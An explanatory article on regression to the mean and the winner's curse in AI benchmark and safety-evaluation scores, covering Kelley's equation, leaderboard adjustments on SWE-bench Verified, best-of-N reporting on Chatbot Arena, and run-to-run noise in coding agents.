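# Regression to the mean in narrow benchmark and safety-evaluation results

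## What regression to the mean is and when a re-run shows it

Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually high or low results to be less extreme when measured again. It occurs when a measurement reflects both lasting qualities and chance, as exam marks and blood pressure readings do. The percentage of test problems a developer reports that an AI system solved also reflects both, and part of that score would have been different on another day.

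The accidental part of a score is usually too small to matter unless the result is close. In one invented example, system A solves 357 of 500 programming problems and system B solves 355, which puts A at the top of the table with 71.4% to B's 71.0%. In another, a safety team tests whether a model can break into practice computer networks, having decided in advance that a success rate of 50% or more will call for stricter safeguards. The model gets into 52 of 100 networks. If both tests were repeated, A could lose its lead and the model could fall below the threshold. Whether to expect the scores themselves to rise or fall is a separate question with a different answer.

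### Runs, scores and luck

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A run is one pass of one system through the tasks, and the score is usually the percentage it got right. A re-run is a second evaluation of the same system, on either the same tasks or new ones. The choice of tasks determines which kinds of luck can differ between the two runs.

Part of the luck in a score changes with every run, even on the same tasks. A language model picks each word or word fragment at random from a weighted list, so it can solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next. The grader, whether a person or another model, may accept a borderline answer once and reject it the next time. The computing environment also varies, and a slow server can push a program past its time limit. Variation from all these sources is called run noise.

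The choice of tasks is another source of luck, called task-sampling noise. Any benchmark contains only some of the problems it could have contained, and those may happen to suit A. A re-run on the same 500 problems keeps that advantage, and only new problems can remove it. OnlineStatBook's *Regression Toward the Mean*, a page from an online statistics textbook, illustrates both kinds of luck with a student whose one weak topic barely came up in the exam and another who wavered between two methods and happened to pick the right one.

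The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the system's average over endless re-runs. When an evaluator picks n tasks at random from a large pool and marks each answer right or wrong, a success rate p has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many tasks. For 52 successes in 100, the standard error is 5 percentage points. For A and B, on 500 problems, it is 2 points each, which is five times A's lead. This formula covers both kinds of luck, so it suits a re-run on new tasks. Scores would vary less in a re-run on the same tasks.

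### Galton's families

In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Francis Galton compared the heights of about 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put the sexes on one scale, then averaged each couple's heights into a "mid-parent" height. The average height was 68¼ inches. The children of tall couples were also tall, but on average they were only two-thirds as far above 68¼ inches as their mid-parent height. If a couple's mid-parent height was three inches above the average, their children would be about two inches above it. The children of short couples were closer to the average in the same proportion.

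Galton's table shows regression in both directions, from parents to children and from children to parents. Starting from the children, he found that a man's mid-parent deviated only one-third as far from the average as the man himself. (The fraction is smaller in this direction because the average of two people varies less than the height of one.) Galton's own explanation suggested a force that drags families toward the middle: he compared a child's remoter ancestors, who are average on the whole, to water that dilutes the parents' wine. But height does not pass from children to parents, so inheritance alone cannot explain the regression. Galton also observed that the population did not bunch up over time. Each generation had as many people in any given range of heights as the one before, since ordinary parents kept having some very tall children.

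*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) treats regression to the mean as a purely statistical effect that appears whenever two paired measurements correlate imperfectly, both forward and backward in time. It explains the effect with Galton's quincunx, a board on which balls fall through rows of pins. If you stop the balls halfway down, note their positions and then let them fall the rest of the way, the balls that finish far to the left were, on average, nearer the centre at the halfway point, because more balls were near the centre and could move outward. The same reasoning applies to high benchmark scores. Around any score well above the average, there are more slightly weaker systems that scored high by chance than slightly stronger ones that scored low by chance.

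### The model

Galton's two measurements came from different people. A re-run measures one system twice, and the theory for that case comes from educational testing. It starts from a single line:

observed score = long-run average + noise

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define the long-run average, which testers call the true score, as the average observed score over repetitions of the measurement. On this view, it is not a deeper fact about what the examinee knows. It is also undefined until someone specifies whether repetitions use the same questions, the same markers and the same day. Lee and Harris hold that no single definition is right for every purpose. A system therefore has one long-run average on A and B's 500 problems and another on all the problems of that sort that anyone might write.

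Noise is the difference between a run's score and the long-run average, and it averages zero over the repetitions. A fault that recurs in every run shifts that average instead of adding noise. For example, if a grader always rejects a valid format, it lowers the average, and no number of re-runs with the same grader will expose the fault.

Now suppose an evaluator has one score, x, and knows nothing else about the system except that it belongs to some set of comparable systems. Call that set the reference group and its average m. The score to expect from a re-run is then

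m + r(x − m)

where r is the reliability of the scores, the share of their variance that comes from real differences between systems:

r = variance between systems ÷ (variance between systems + noise variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the variance between systems is the variance of their long-run averages. If luck accounts for a fifth of the variance in observed scores, then on average a fifth of any system's distance from the group's mean is luck. Luck in the re-run is new and averages zero, so that fifth tends to disappear. The best forecast of a system's new score is its old score when r is 1, because none of the variance is luck, and the group's mean when r is 0, because all of it is.

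Testers call this Kelley's equation, after the American psychologist Truman Kelley. Wainer (2000), in *Kelley's Paradox*, describes the best estimate as the observed score moved toward the mean of the examinee's group by an amount that depends on the test's reliability. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, points out that the equation assumes a straight-line relation between observed and true scores, which the basic model does not guarantee. (The line is exactly straight if both the long-run averages and the noise follow bell curves.) The estimates are also biased for individuals, so a system whose long-run average is far above its group's will, on average, get an estimate that is too low. In return, the errors are smaller across the group as a whole, because their variance shrinks from the noise variance to r times the noise variance.

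The equation does well on real repeat measurements. In a talk, the medical statistician Bland (2004) used data from 185 students whose pulse two observers had each counted. The first counts averaged 72.6 beats a minute, and the correlation between the two counts was 0.675. That correlation serves as r because, when two measurements have independent noise, only real differences between students make them correlate. Students with a first count above 90 averaged 100.2. The equation predicts an average of 72.6 + 0.675 × 27.6, or 91.2, for their second count, and the observed average was 90.4, although nobody had done anything to slow their hearts. Students with a first count in the seventies, close to the average, went up by about one beat.

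A test's reliability depends heavily on who takes it, although Lee and Harris note that its standard error depends relatively little on this. Suppose a benchmark has a standard error of 2 points. If the long-run averages of the systems tested have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability r is 100/104, or 0.96, but if the standard deviation is only 1 point, r is 1/5. The same benchmark can therefore rank a mixed group of systems almost perfectly and still be close to useless for ranking the leaders among themselves.

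### Selection

A drop on the second measurement requires both noise and a case that someone picked by its score. According to Brennan, errors average zero in any subgroup of examinees, provided that nobody chose the subgroup by its observed scores. A laboratory that re-runs every system should therefore see the gains and losses cancel. If it re-runs only the top scorers, it should see a fall, and if it re-runs only the failures, it should see a recovery. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a paper in an epidemiology journal, reports that the effect becomes more noticeable as measurement error grows and when researchers follow up only a subsample that they selected by its baseline value.

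A medical example from Bland shows how large regression to the mean can be. An Australian trial of a treatment for mild hypertension admitted patients whose diastolic blood pressure averaged between 95 and 110 at screening. The group average then fell from 100.4 to 93.9 among patients who took a placebo and from 100.5 to 88.3 among those who took the drug. The fall in the placebo group was more than half as large as the fall in the drug group, and it was steepest for the patients who had started highest. A safety team that patches a model after a bad score and then retests it has no placebo group for comparison, and the score would probably improve somewhat even if the patch did nothing.

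### Why a reversal is a different thing

A's lead of 0.4 points might vanish on a re-run, but this is usually a simple reversal rather than regression to the mean. A reversal is a re-run that puts the other system ahead, or puts the result on the other side of the threshold. It can happen whenever the margin is small compared with the noise, and the lead can as easily grow to three points as turn into a deficit of two. Regression to the mean requires a score far from its group's average, which a narrow margin does not imply, and it predictably moves that score toward the average.

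Some invented numbers keep the two apart. Say that comparable systems average 71%, that their long-run averages spread 4 points around that figure, and that the standard error is 2 points, so that r = 16/20 = 0.8. The re-run uses new tasks, and each system's luck is independent of the other's. (If both systems face the same tasks, part of the luck is common to both and cancels out of the gap.)

| Illustrative case | First scores | Expected re-run scores | Chance of a reversal |
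|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap, ordinary scores | 71.4 and 71.0 | 71.3 and 71.0 | 47% |
| Narrow gap, high scores | 81.4 and 81.0 | 79.3 and 79.0 | 47% |
| Wide gap, ordinary scores | 74.0 and 68.0 | 73.4 and 68.6 | 10% |
| Wide gap, high scores | 81.4 and 75.4 | 79.3 and 74.5 | 10% |

The chance that two systems swap places in a re-run depends on the gap between their scores, not on how high the scores are. Each score's expected movement depends only on its distance from 71. When two high scores are close together, the leader may well lose two points and first place in the same re-run. It loses first place because the systems were nearly level to begin with. An onlooker may blame the two lost points, but the runner-up should lose two points as well.

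Regression alone never changes the expected order of systems in the same group, because every score keeps the same fraction of its distance from the same mean. Brennan makes this point about exam candidates but adds that the ranking of a whole class will very likely change if men regress to the men's average and women to the women's. The same could happen to A and B. If systems related to A average 60% and those related to B average 75%, again with r at 0.8, the expected re-run scores are 69.1 for A and 71.8 for B. B is then expected to score higher, even though A won the first run.

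### A score of 52% against a limit of 50%

The group matters even more for a threshold verdict, where a score must fall on one side or the other. The model in the earlier example broke into 52 of 100 practice networks, with a standard error of 5 points. If the long-run success rates of comparable systems have a standard deviation of 10 points, then r = 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8. The safety team repeats the test on 100 new networks of the same kind. The figures that follow are illustrative calculations.

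If comparable systems average 40%, the expected score is 40 + 0.8 × 12, or 49.6%, just under the limit. If they average 60%, it is 60 − 0.8 × 8, or 53.6%, so the model should do better on the re-run than it did the first time. The chance of a repeat verdict also depends on two uncertainties. The model's long-run average has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points around the estimate (the square root of 0.8 × 25), and the re-run has its own standard error of 5 points. Combined, these give a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. The chance of again scoring 50% or more is therefore about 48% in the weaker group and about 70% in the stronger one. Those figures treat the score as continuous, and counting in whole networks raises them to about 51% and 73%.

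The model, its score and the limit are the same in both cases. The equation does not include the limit, so borderline results have no general tendency to move back under a threshold or away from it. The score regresses toward its group's mean, and the effect on the verdict depends on where that mean lies relative to the limit.

If the safety team left other systems' results out of its estimate, it would expect 52% again and put the chance of staying at or above the limit at about 61%. Examiners face the same choice. *Correcting for Bias* (Brennan and Lee, 2006) describes a procedure for pass/fail tests that needs each candidate's unknown true score, and the procedure's inventor suggested using either the raw score or Kelley's regressed score instead. The choice matters less with more testing. With 208 successes in 400 trials, the score is still 52%, but the standard error falls to 2.5 points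 and r rises to 0.94. The expected re-run scores move to 51.3% and 52.5%, both over the limit, and the chances of a repeat verdict move to about 65% and 76%.

The safety team probably cares whether the model's long-run average is over 50%, which is slightly different from what a re-run shows. After the original 100 trials, the chance that the long-run average is over 50% is about 46% if the group averages 40%, and about 79% if it averages 60%. The figures for the re-run are closer to 50% because luck also affects the re-run's result.

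Identical scores can have different forecasts if they come from different groups. Shiffrin and colleagues discuss a well-known example that the statistician Frederic Lord devised in 1967. A school weighs its pupils at the start and end of the year, and neither the boys' average nor the girls' average changes. If a boy and a girl weigh the same in the autumn, and he is light for a boy while she is heavy for a girl, then by summer he will probably have gained weight and she will probably have lost some, though the school caused neither change. Statisticians still disagree about what the example shows, and *Scientific Misunderstanding*, a reply to Shiffrin and colleagues, objects that the expected change depends on which group the analyst assigns the pupil to.

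People disagree about how far to trust a narrow result. Some think evaluators should lower a narrow winner's score straight away, because the top score in a field probably benefited from luck (the "winner's curse"). Others treat a narrow lead as a tie until a re-run separates the two systems. Still others think narrow results mostly hold up, and that when a score does fall on a later test, the more likely reason is that the test changed.

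## The case for marking down narrow winners

The argument for lowering a winner's score is that the top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high. Any one system's score, taken alone, is about as likely to be too low as too high. But sorting entries by score favors strong systems and, among systems of similar strength, the ones that had good luck. The resulting overstatement is called the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions of oil leases, where the company that bid the most for a field had often overestimated the oil in it.

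The winner's curse is regression to the mean for a result picked because it was the highest. If all the contenders are equally good, the reliability r is zero, and the winner's entire lead over the group average should disappear on new tasks.

### How large the overstatement is

If two equally good systems have scores with the same standard error, s, and independent noise that follows a bell curve, the winner's score is on average about 0.56s too high. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. That average is unbiased, so the winner's expected overstatement is half the expected gap. The difference between the scores follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of √2 × s. Its average size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times that standard deviation, which makes the expected gap about 1.13s.

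For J equally good systems the formula is

expected overstatement = s × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_J)]

where each Z is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and E stands for the expected value. The multiplier is 0.56 for two systems, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. It keeps growing with the number of contenders, but more and more slowly.

Suppose ten systems would each solve 75% of all problems of some kind, and a benchmark contains 500 of those problems. Each score has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the highest of the ten will be on average 3.0 points too high, at about 78%. The second-highest will be about 1.9 points too high, so the winner is expected to lead an equally good system by about one point.

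That calculation assumes the noise in each system's score is independent. On a real benchmark, all ten systems attempt the same 500 problems, so an easy selection raises every score together. If the noise in any two scores has a correlation of 0.7, then 70% of the noise variance is common to all ten systems. This shared noise averages zero and doesn't affect which system wins. Only the other 30% can, so s is multiplied by √0.3, and the expected overstatement falls from 3.0 points to 1.6.

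These figures are averages over narrow and wide wins, but the expected overstatement depends on the gap. If two systems are equally good, the winner's score is expected to be too high by half the observed gap. In the earlier example, A and B each had a standard error of 2 points, so the formula gives an average overstatement of 1.1 points across all contests of that kind. But A led by only 0.4 points, so if the two systems are equal, its score is only about 0.2 points above the level that their combined results support. A narrow win over a single rival is therefore no reason for a large markdown.

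The number of systems compared is a better reason to mark down a narrow winner. If two of the ten systems in the illustration finish almost level at the top, and their luck is independent, both scores are still about two points too high on average, because both systems also beat eight others of equal ability.

### Estimating it from a real leaderboard

The formula requires equally good systems and a known correlation, and real leaderboards supply neither. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the overstatement from the benchmark's own results instead. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from 12 public code repositories. An entry on its leaderboard is usually a language model together with the agent software that lets it read and edit code. Their snapshot, from February 2026, has 173 entries. The procedure for the top score has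 five steps:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keep every entry's result on each task drawn.
2. Work out all 173 scores on the drawn tasks and rank the entries again.
3. Take the entry that came first and subtract its score on the full 500 tasks from its score on the draw.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because luck is larger on a shorter test.

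In each draw, the 500 tasks represent the unlimited supply of possible problems, and the 268 tasks represent the benchmark. The winner's score on all 500 tasks is known, so subtracting it from the winner's score on the 268 gives the overstatement, which can't be observed in a real contest. Drawing whole tasks, with all 173 results attached, preserves the correlations between entries, so they don't have to be estimated.

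The number 268 is 500 raised to the power 0.9, rounded down. Statisticians more often draw as many tasks as the original set contains, but that works badly when entries have similar scores. Two equally good systems will nearly always score slightly differently on 500 tasks, and draws of 500 would reproduce this accidental gap as if it were a real difference in ability. Smaller draws have more noise relative to the gap, so closely matched systems swap ranks more often, as they would on a new benchmark.

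Repeating the subtraction for second place, third place and so on gives an adjustment for every rank. Each adjustment applies to whichever system holds that rank. Xu and colleagues publish these adjustments, along with measures of the ranking's uncertainty, in a format they call RULER.

Two entries tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%. The procedure estimates an overstatement of 1.12 points for first place and less for second, so both leaders are lowered by the average of the two, 0.90, to 78.3%. The third entry drops by 0.60, from 78.8% to 78.2%. The leaders stay ahead, but their lead shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1.

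The repeated draws also show how easily the order could have been different. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third entry came first in 26.4%. In the middle 80% of draws, each leader finished between first and sixth. Xu and colleagues form the top tier by adding entries in table order for as long as the 80% ranges of all its members share at least one place. This gives a top tier of 13 entries, whose ranges all include sixth place. The tier's size depends on the choice of 80%, and ranges that cover 99% of the draws expand it to 29 entries.

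The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points, the amount by which the 2026 leaders' scores are too high. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a record only when their lead exceeds the estimated inflation. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it compares the difference between two scores with the inflation in only one of them. The old record was also a winning score on the same 500 tasks, so it was probably too high as well. Most of the inflation therefore cancels in the difference between the two records, just as it did between first and third place. A new record that leads by half a point is doubtful mainly because the noise in the difference is larger than half a point.

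### Fourteen benchmarks

Xu and colleagues adjusted the top scores on 14 benchmarks by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. Seven of the adjustments were above one point, and on 12 of the 14 benchmarks more than one system belonged to the top tier. The table shows six of the benchmarks. LiveBench and WildBench are general tests for language models, and the Tau2 tests simulate customer service.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score (%) | Adjusted (%) | Systems in top tier |
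|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

The two largest adjustments come from the two tests with only 50 tasks. The adjustment also depends on the leader's margin, because luck can inflate a winner's score by much only if it could also have produced a different winner. On Tau2 Telecom, which has 114 tasks, the adjustment is just 0.18 points because the leader is well ahead of the rest and took first place in 94% of the draws.

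For a fixed set of closely matched systems, the expected overstatement shrinks in proportion to the standard error, so halving the overstatement also takes about four times as many tasks. By this rule, a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would need about 630 tasks to reduce the inflation of the top score to one point, 2,500 for half a point and 63,000 for a tenth. Anyone is unlikely to write 63,000 software problems with working tests. Benchmarks of practical size will therefore keep inflating the top score wherever the leaders are close, and on this view the sensible response is to publish the estimate next to the score.

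### Whether the adjustment works

Nobody knows the true averages of the systems on these leaderboards, so Xu and colleagues tested the method in two indirect ways. In the first, they split each benchmark's tasks at random into halves. They used one half to rank the systems and calculate the adjustments, then scored the systems again on the other half, which had played no part in choosing the winner. They did this 200 times for each benchmark. On average the winner's first score differed from its second by 2.38 points, and the adjustment reduced this to 0.73. (Half a benchmark has about 1.4 times the inflation of the whole, so 2.38 points is more than the published scores would suffer.)

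The results behind the average are uneven. On SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment reduced the error from 1.96 points to 0.18. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, it reduced the error from 7.83 points to 3.22, which is still larger than most of the gaps people argue about. On Tau2 Airline, the adjustment was too large and turned an error of 4.35 points into one of 1.59 in the other direction. It increased the average error on Tau2 Telecom and a pooled version of LiveBench, both of which had a clear leader whose score had little inflation to remove.

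The second test was a simulation. Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the SWE-bench Verified results, in which each system has an ability and each task has a difficulty that affects every system. They used the model to generate 100 artificial benchmarks, for which they knew every system's true average. On average, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high before the adjustment and 0.21 points too high after it.

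The typical size of the error in a single winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55. The adjustment removes the bias but not the random error, which can go in either direction. A score marked down from 79.2% to 78.3% is a fairer estimate, but it could easily still be off by 1.5 points, far more than the 0.1 points that now separate first place from third.

### Best-of-N reporting

The RULER adjustment treats the 173 entries as given. If a developer ran one system five times and submitted only the best run, that selection happened before the leaderboard existed, and redrawing the tasks cannot reveal it. The same formula applies to this practice, known as best-of-N reporting, where J is now the number of attempts.

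The best-documented dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests and concluded that some companies had been testing several unreleased variants of a model at once and publishing a rating only for the one they preferred. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

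Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators that they were the same. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. They then submitted two different late-stage variants of a larger model, which were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A developer who published only the better rating would have gained several places in either case, and in the first case the gain would have been pure luck.

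The paper also includes a simulation in which the variants' ratings varied at random around 1200, but it reports the result inconsistently. Its summary says that testing 10 variants gains about 100 points, but its main text says that testing 20 gains about 50.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It rejected the simulated gain, arguing that its size depended entirely on how much variation between variants the simulation assumed. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points for the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, and that a policy it published in March 2024 allowed any provider to test variants.

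*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that supports the operators' position, gives two reasons why the best of many variants gets a high rating. The variant may be better than the others, which is what a benchmark is meant to detect, or it may have had lucky votes. Only the part due to luck is inflation. This distinction is sound, and it weakens the larger simulated figures, which mix the two. It also applies to the 38-point gap between the late-stage variants, some of which may be real because the two models were different. It does not apply to the identical copies, since none was better than another.

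The two sides' figures for luck are closer than they appear. The ratings of the identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, each rating had a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. On average, the better of two such ratings would be about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. The operators' figure of 11 points for the best of 50 corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points, as expected if those ratings were based on more votes. Both figures fit the same formula, and the inflation depends mainly on how many votes a variant has when its developer makes the choice.

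Eleven points is small beside 100, but it could still decide a narrow result. In the experiment with identical copies, four models fitted into a gap of 17 points. New votes correct the rating only gradually if the operators keep counting the old ones. Suppose a developer picks a variant after 3,000 votes and its rating is 11 points too high. After another 2,000 votes, the first 3,000 still make up three-fifths of the total, and the rating is about 6.6 points too high. Counting only the votes cast after the choice would remove the inflation at once. As a partial remedy, LMArena announced that it would label a released model's rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

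In an earlier reply, the operators said they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison quoted this on his weblog and objected that it missed the point about cherry-picking. He was right as far as the statistics go, because if a company releases whichever variant scored highest, the published score is still the highest one.

### Prompts tuned on a benchmark

Selection also happens within a single entry. The wording of the instructions given to a language model can change its score by several points, so developers often try many prompts, sometimes with software that generates and tests them automatically. The best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it is too high, for the same reason as a leaderboard winner's. A customer needs to know how well the whole procedure of tuning a prompt and then using it would do on new questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*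 (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from knowing which prompt did best on the questions used to choose it.

Their protocol, SIREN, begins after tuning. The developer fixes a shortlist of prompts and sets aside a pool of questions that weren't used in tuning. The evaluator randomly splits the pool in two and uses the prompts' scores on one part to set each prompt's weight. The evaluator then takes the weighted average of their scores on the other part, so no question is used both to choose a prompt and to grade it within the same split. The evaluator repeats this with ten different splits and reports the mean.

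Zhang and colleagues tested the protocol on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, using 11 open-weight models, two tuning methods and four tuning budgets. The best prompt's score on the whole pool was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average, depending on the subject and tuning method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference value. Of the 44 cases in which law prompts were tuned by random search, the best prompt's score correctly showed whether tuning had helped in only 15, compared with 42 for SIREN.

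Those comparisons favor SIREN because the reference value comes from SIREN's own rule for weighting prompts. The rule also gives higher-scoring prompts only slightly more weight. Each prompt's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a prompt that answers 35% of the questions correctly gets only about 5% more weight than one that answers 30%. The reference is therefore close to a plain average of the whole shortlist, and the score of a prompt that really is better will look inflated beside it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences combine estimation error with differences between the reporting rules.

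Another of their comparisons comes closer to isolating the luck. They chose the best prompt on one part of the pool, scored it on the other and averaged the results over ten splits. This follows the ordinary practice of using the single best prompt, but scores it on questions that didn't influence the choice. The best prompt's score on the full pool was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average in all four combinations of subject and tuning method. Even that gap may slightly overstate the luck, because choosing a prompt on fewer questions leads to somewhat worse choices. These experiments reasonably support a markdown of just under one point, and three points is too much. One point would still be enough to reverse many close comparisons between a tuned prompt and the default.

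### What the adjustment assumes

Xu and colleagues prove that their method removes the main part of the inflation as a benchmark grows, if the systems fall into clearly separated groups whose members are exactly equal. They use exact ties as an approximation for real systems that are too close to separate, and they warn that when the real differences are about as large as the noise, the adjustment can remove too little inflation or too much.

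A simulation of two systems on 500 tasks illustrates the danger. When the true success rates are 50.0% and 50.5%, the worse system wins 43% of the time and the winner's score is about 1.2 points too high, much as the formula for two equal systems predicts. The adjustment removes about one point of that inflation. When the true rates are 50% and 60%, the better system nearly always wins and its score is inflated by less than a hundredth of a point, but the adjustment still lowers its score by 0.18 points on average. The method is therefore least reliable when there is a clear winner.

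The result also depends on the number of tasks in each draw, which the theory does not determine. On SWE-bench Verified, draws of 268 tasks gave an overstatement of 1.12 points for first place, while draws of 12 gave 1.91. Xu and colleagues fixed the larger size before looking at the outcomes, and it gave the smallest adjustment of any size they tried on all 14 benchmarks. Very small draws blur real differences between systems, which is a reason to prefer the smaller estimates, but the 0.90 figure is not reliable to the second decimal place.

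The method also treats tasks as independent draws from one large pool. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 repositories, and a system that handles one repository's code well may do well on all of that repository's problems. When Xu and colleagues allowed for correlation among tasks from the same repository, the overstatement for first place hardly changed (1.16 points), but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. The markdown therefore seems fairly secure against this objection, but the claim that 13 entries are indistinguishable seems much less so. On Tau2 Telecom, a similar check raised the adjustment from 0.18 points to 1.05. This suggests that the original adjustment may be too small, but three groups of tasks are too few to estimate reliably by how much.

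The adjustment also assumes that the systems and tasks stay the same and that developers have not adapted to the benchmark. Test problems can leak into a model's training data, and developers can keep revising a system in response to its published score. Xu and colleagues list these problems and selective reporting as separate sources of bias. These would usually push scores up further, so total inflation could be more than 0.90 points, which is an estimate of only one kind.

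The method uses stored results with only one outcome for each entry on each task, so it cannot separate run noise from luck in the choice of tasks. The markdown from 79.2% to 78.3% is a forecast for new problems of the same kind. The leaders' scores might fall by less than 0.9 points in a re-run on the same 500 problems, but an evaluator would have to generate and mark new answers to find out how much less.

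## The case for calling a narrow lead a tie until it is repeated

Researchers who rerun a system on the same tasks find that its score often changes by more than the gaps between leaderboard entries. Many of them conclude that one run isn't enough to rank close systems. Lowering the leader's score, as Xu and colleagues do, gives a fairer estimate of that score, but only more data can add information about which system is better. On this view, a narrow lead counts as a tie until more runs or more tasks separate the systems.

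### Ten runs of the same agent

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents repeatedly on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent combined a language model with agent software, known as a scaffold. The three models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They tested each model with two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym.

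They also tried two settings for temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is: the value the model's developers suggest, and zero, at which the model always picks the most likely word. They ran each of the resulting 12 configurations ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

The best and worst runs of a single configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. These are the results with R2E-Gym:

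| Model | Temperature | Average of ten runs (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Lowest run (%) | Highest run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 21.4 | 26.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 34.4 | 1.5 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 34.9 | 1.5 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 25.2 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 21.6 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 35.4 | 1.7 | 32.0 | 37.8 |

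The tasks were the same in every run, so the variation within each row is run noise.

The first row also shows regression to the mean. Qwen3-32B's best run scored 26.4%, and its other nine averaged about 23.6%. Its worst run scored 21.4%, and the other nine averaged about 24.2%. A developer who published the best run and then re-ran the same tasks should have expected the score to fall by nearly three points with no change to the system. The best-of-N formula predicts a drop of roughly this size. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, it puts the highest of ten runs about 2.2 points above the long-run average, and Qwen3-32B's best run was 2.5 points above the average of all ten.

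DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 were half a point apart with R2E-Gym at their suggested temperatures. If their averages and standard deviations are accurate, the model with the lower average would win about 41% of single-run comparisons. With nano-agent, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%, so one run of each would have been enough to show which was better.

### Why identical runs diverge

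Temperature zero should in principle make every run the same, but the standard deviation was no lower there in any of the six combinations of model and scaffold, and in some it was higher. Ten runs give a standard deviation only to within about a quarter, so the increases may be chance. DeepSWE-preview's average with nano-agent also fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero.

The remaining randomness comes partly from rounding, which depends on the order in which a computer does its calculations. A server that handles many requests at once may change that order depending on its hardware and how it groups the requests. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks.

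Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs to find the first token, or word fragment, at which they differed. All the later text depends on that token. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position was the fifth token at the suggested temperature and the 56th at zero. At both temperatures, the runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text.

In one case, Qwen3-32B had to change part of Django, a Python web framework. Two runs at temperature zero had identical reasoning for 93 tokens. Then one proposed searching for a particular class, and the other proposed checking the source code. The first run then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

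This case shows that a trivial difference can decide an outcome, but not how often it does. The share of tasks with mixed results across repeated attempts is a better indication of that. In five attempts at each task with R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. About 37% of tasks therefore had mixed results, and these tasks produce the run noise. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because early differences have more time to grow, but they did not test this.

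### Repeat runs on other benchmarks

The swings can be much larger on a small benchmark with an unreliable grader. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran one model, MiniMax-M2.7, 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, which tests how well agents use software tools. The scores averaged 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, and ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks).

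The agent caused only part of that spread. On every run, a language model writes new criteria for each task, and a model then judges the agent's work against them. Vaghasiya and colleagues did not grade the same work repeatedly, so their figures don't show how much of the spread came from the agent and how much came from the grading.

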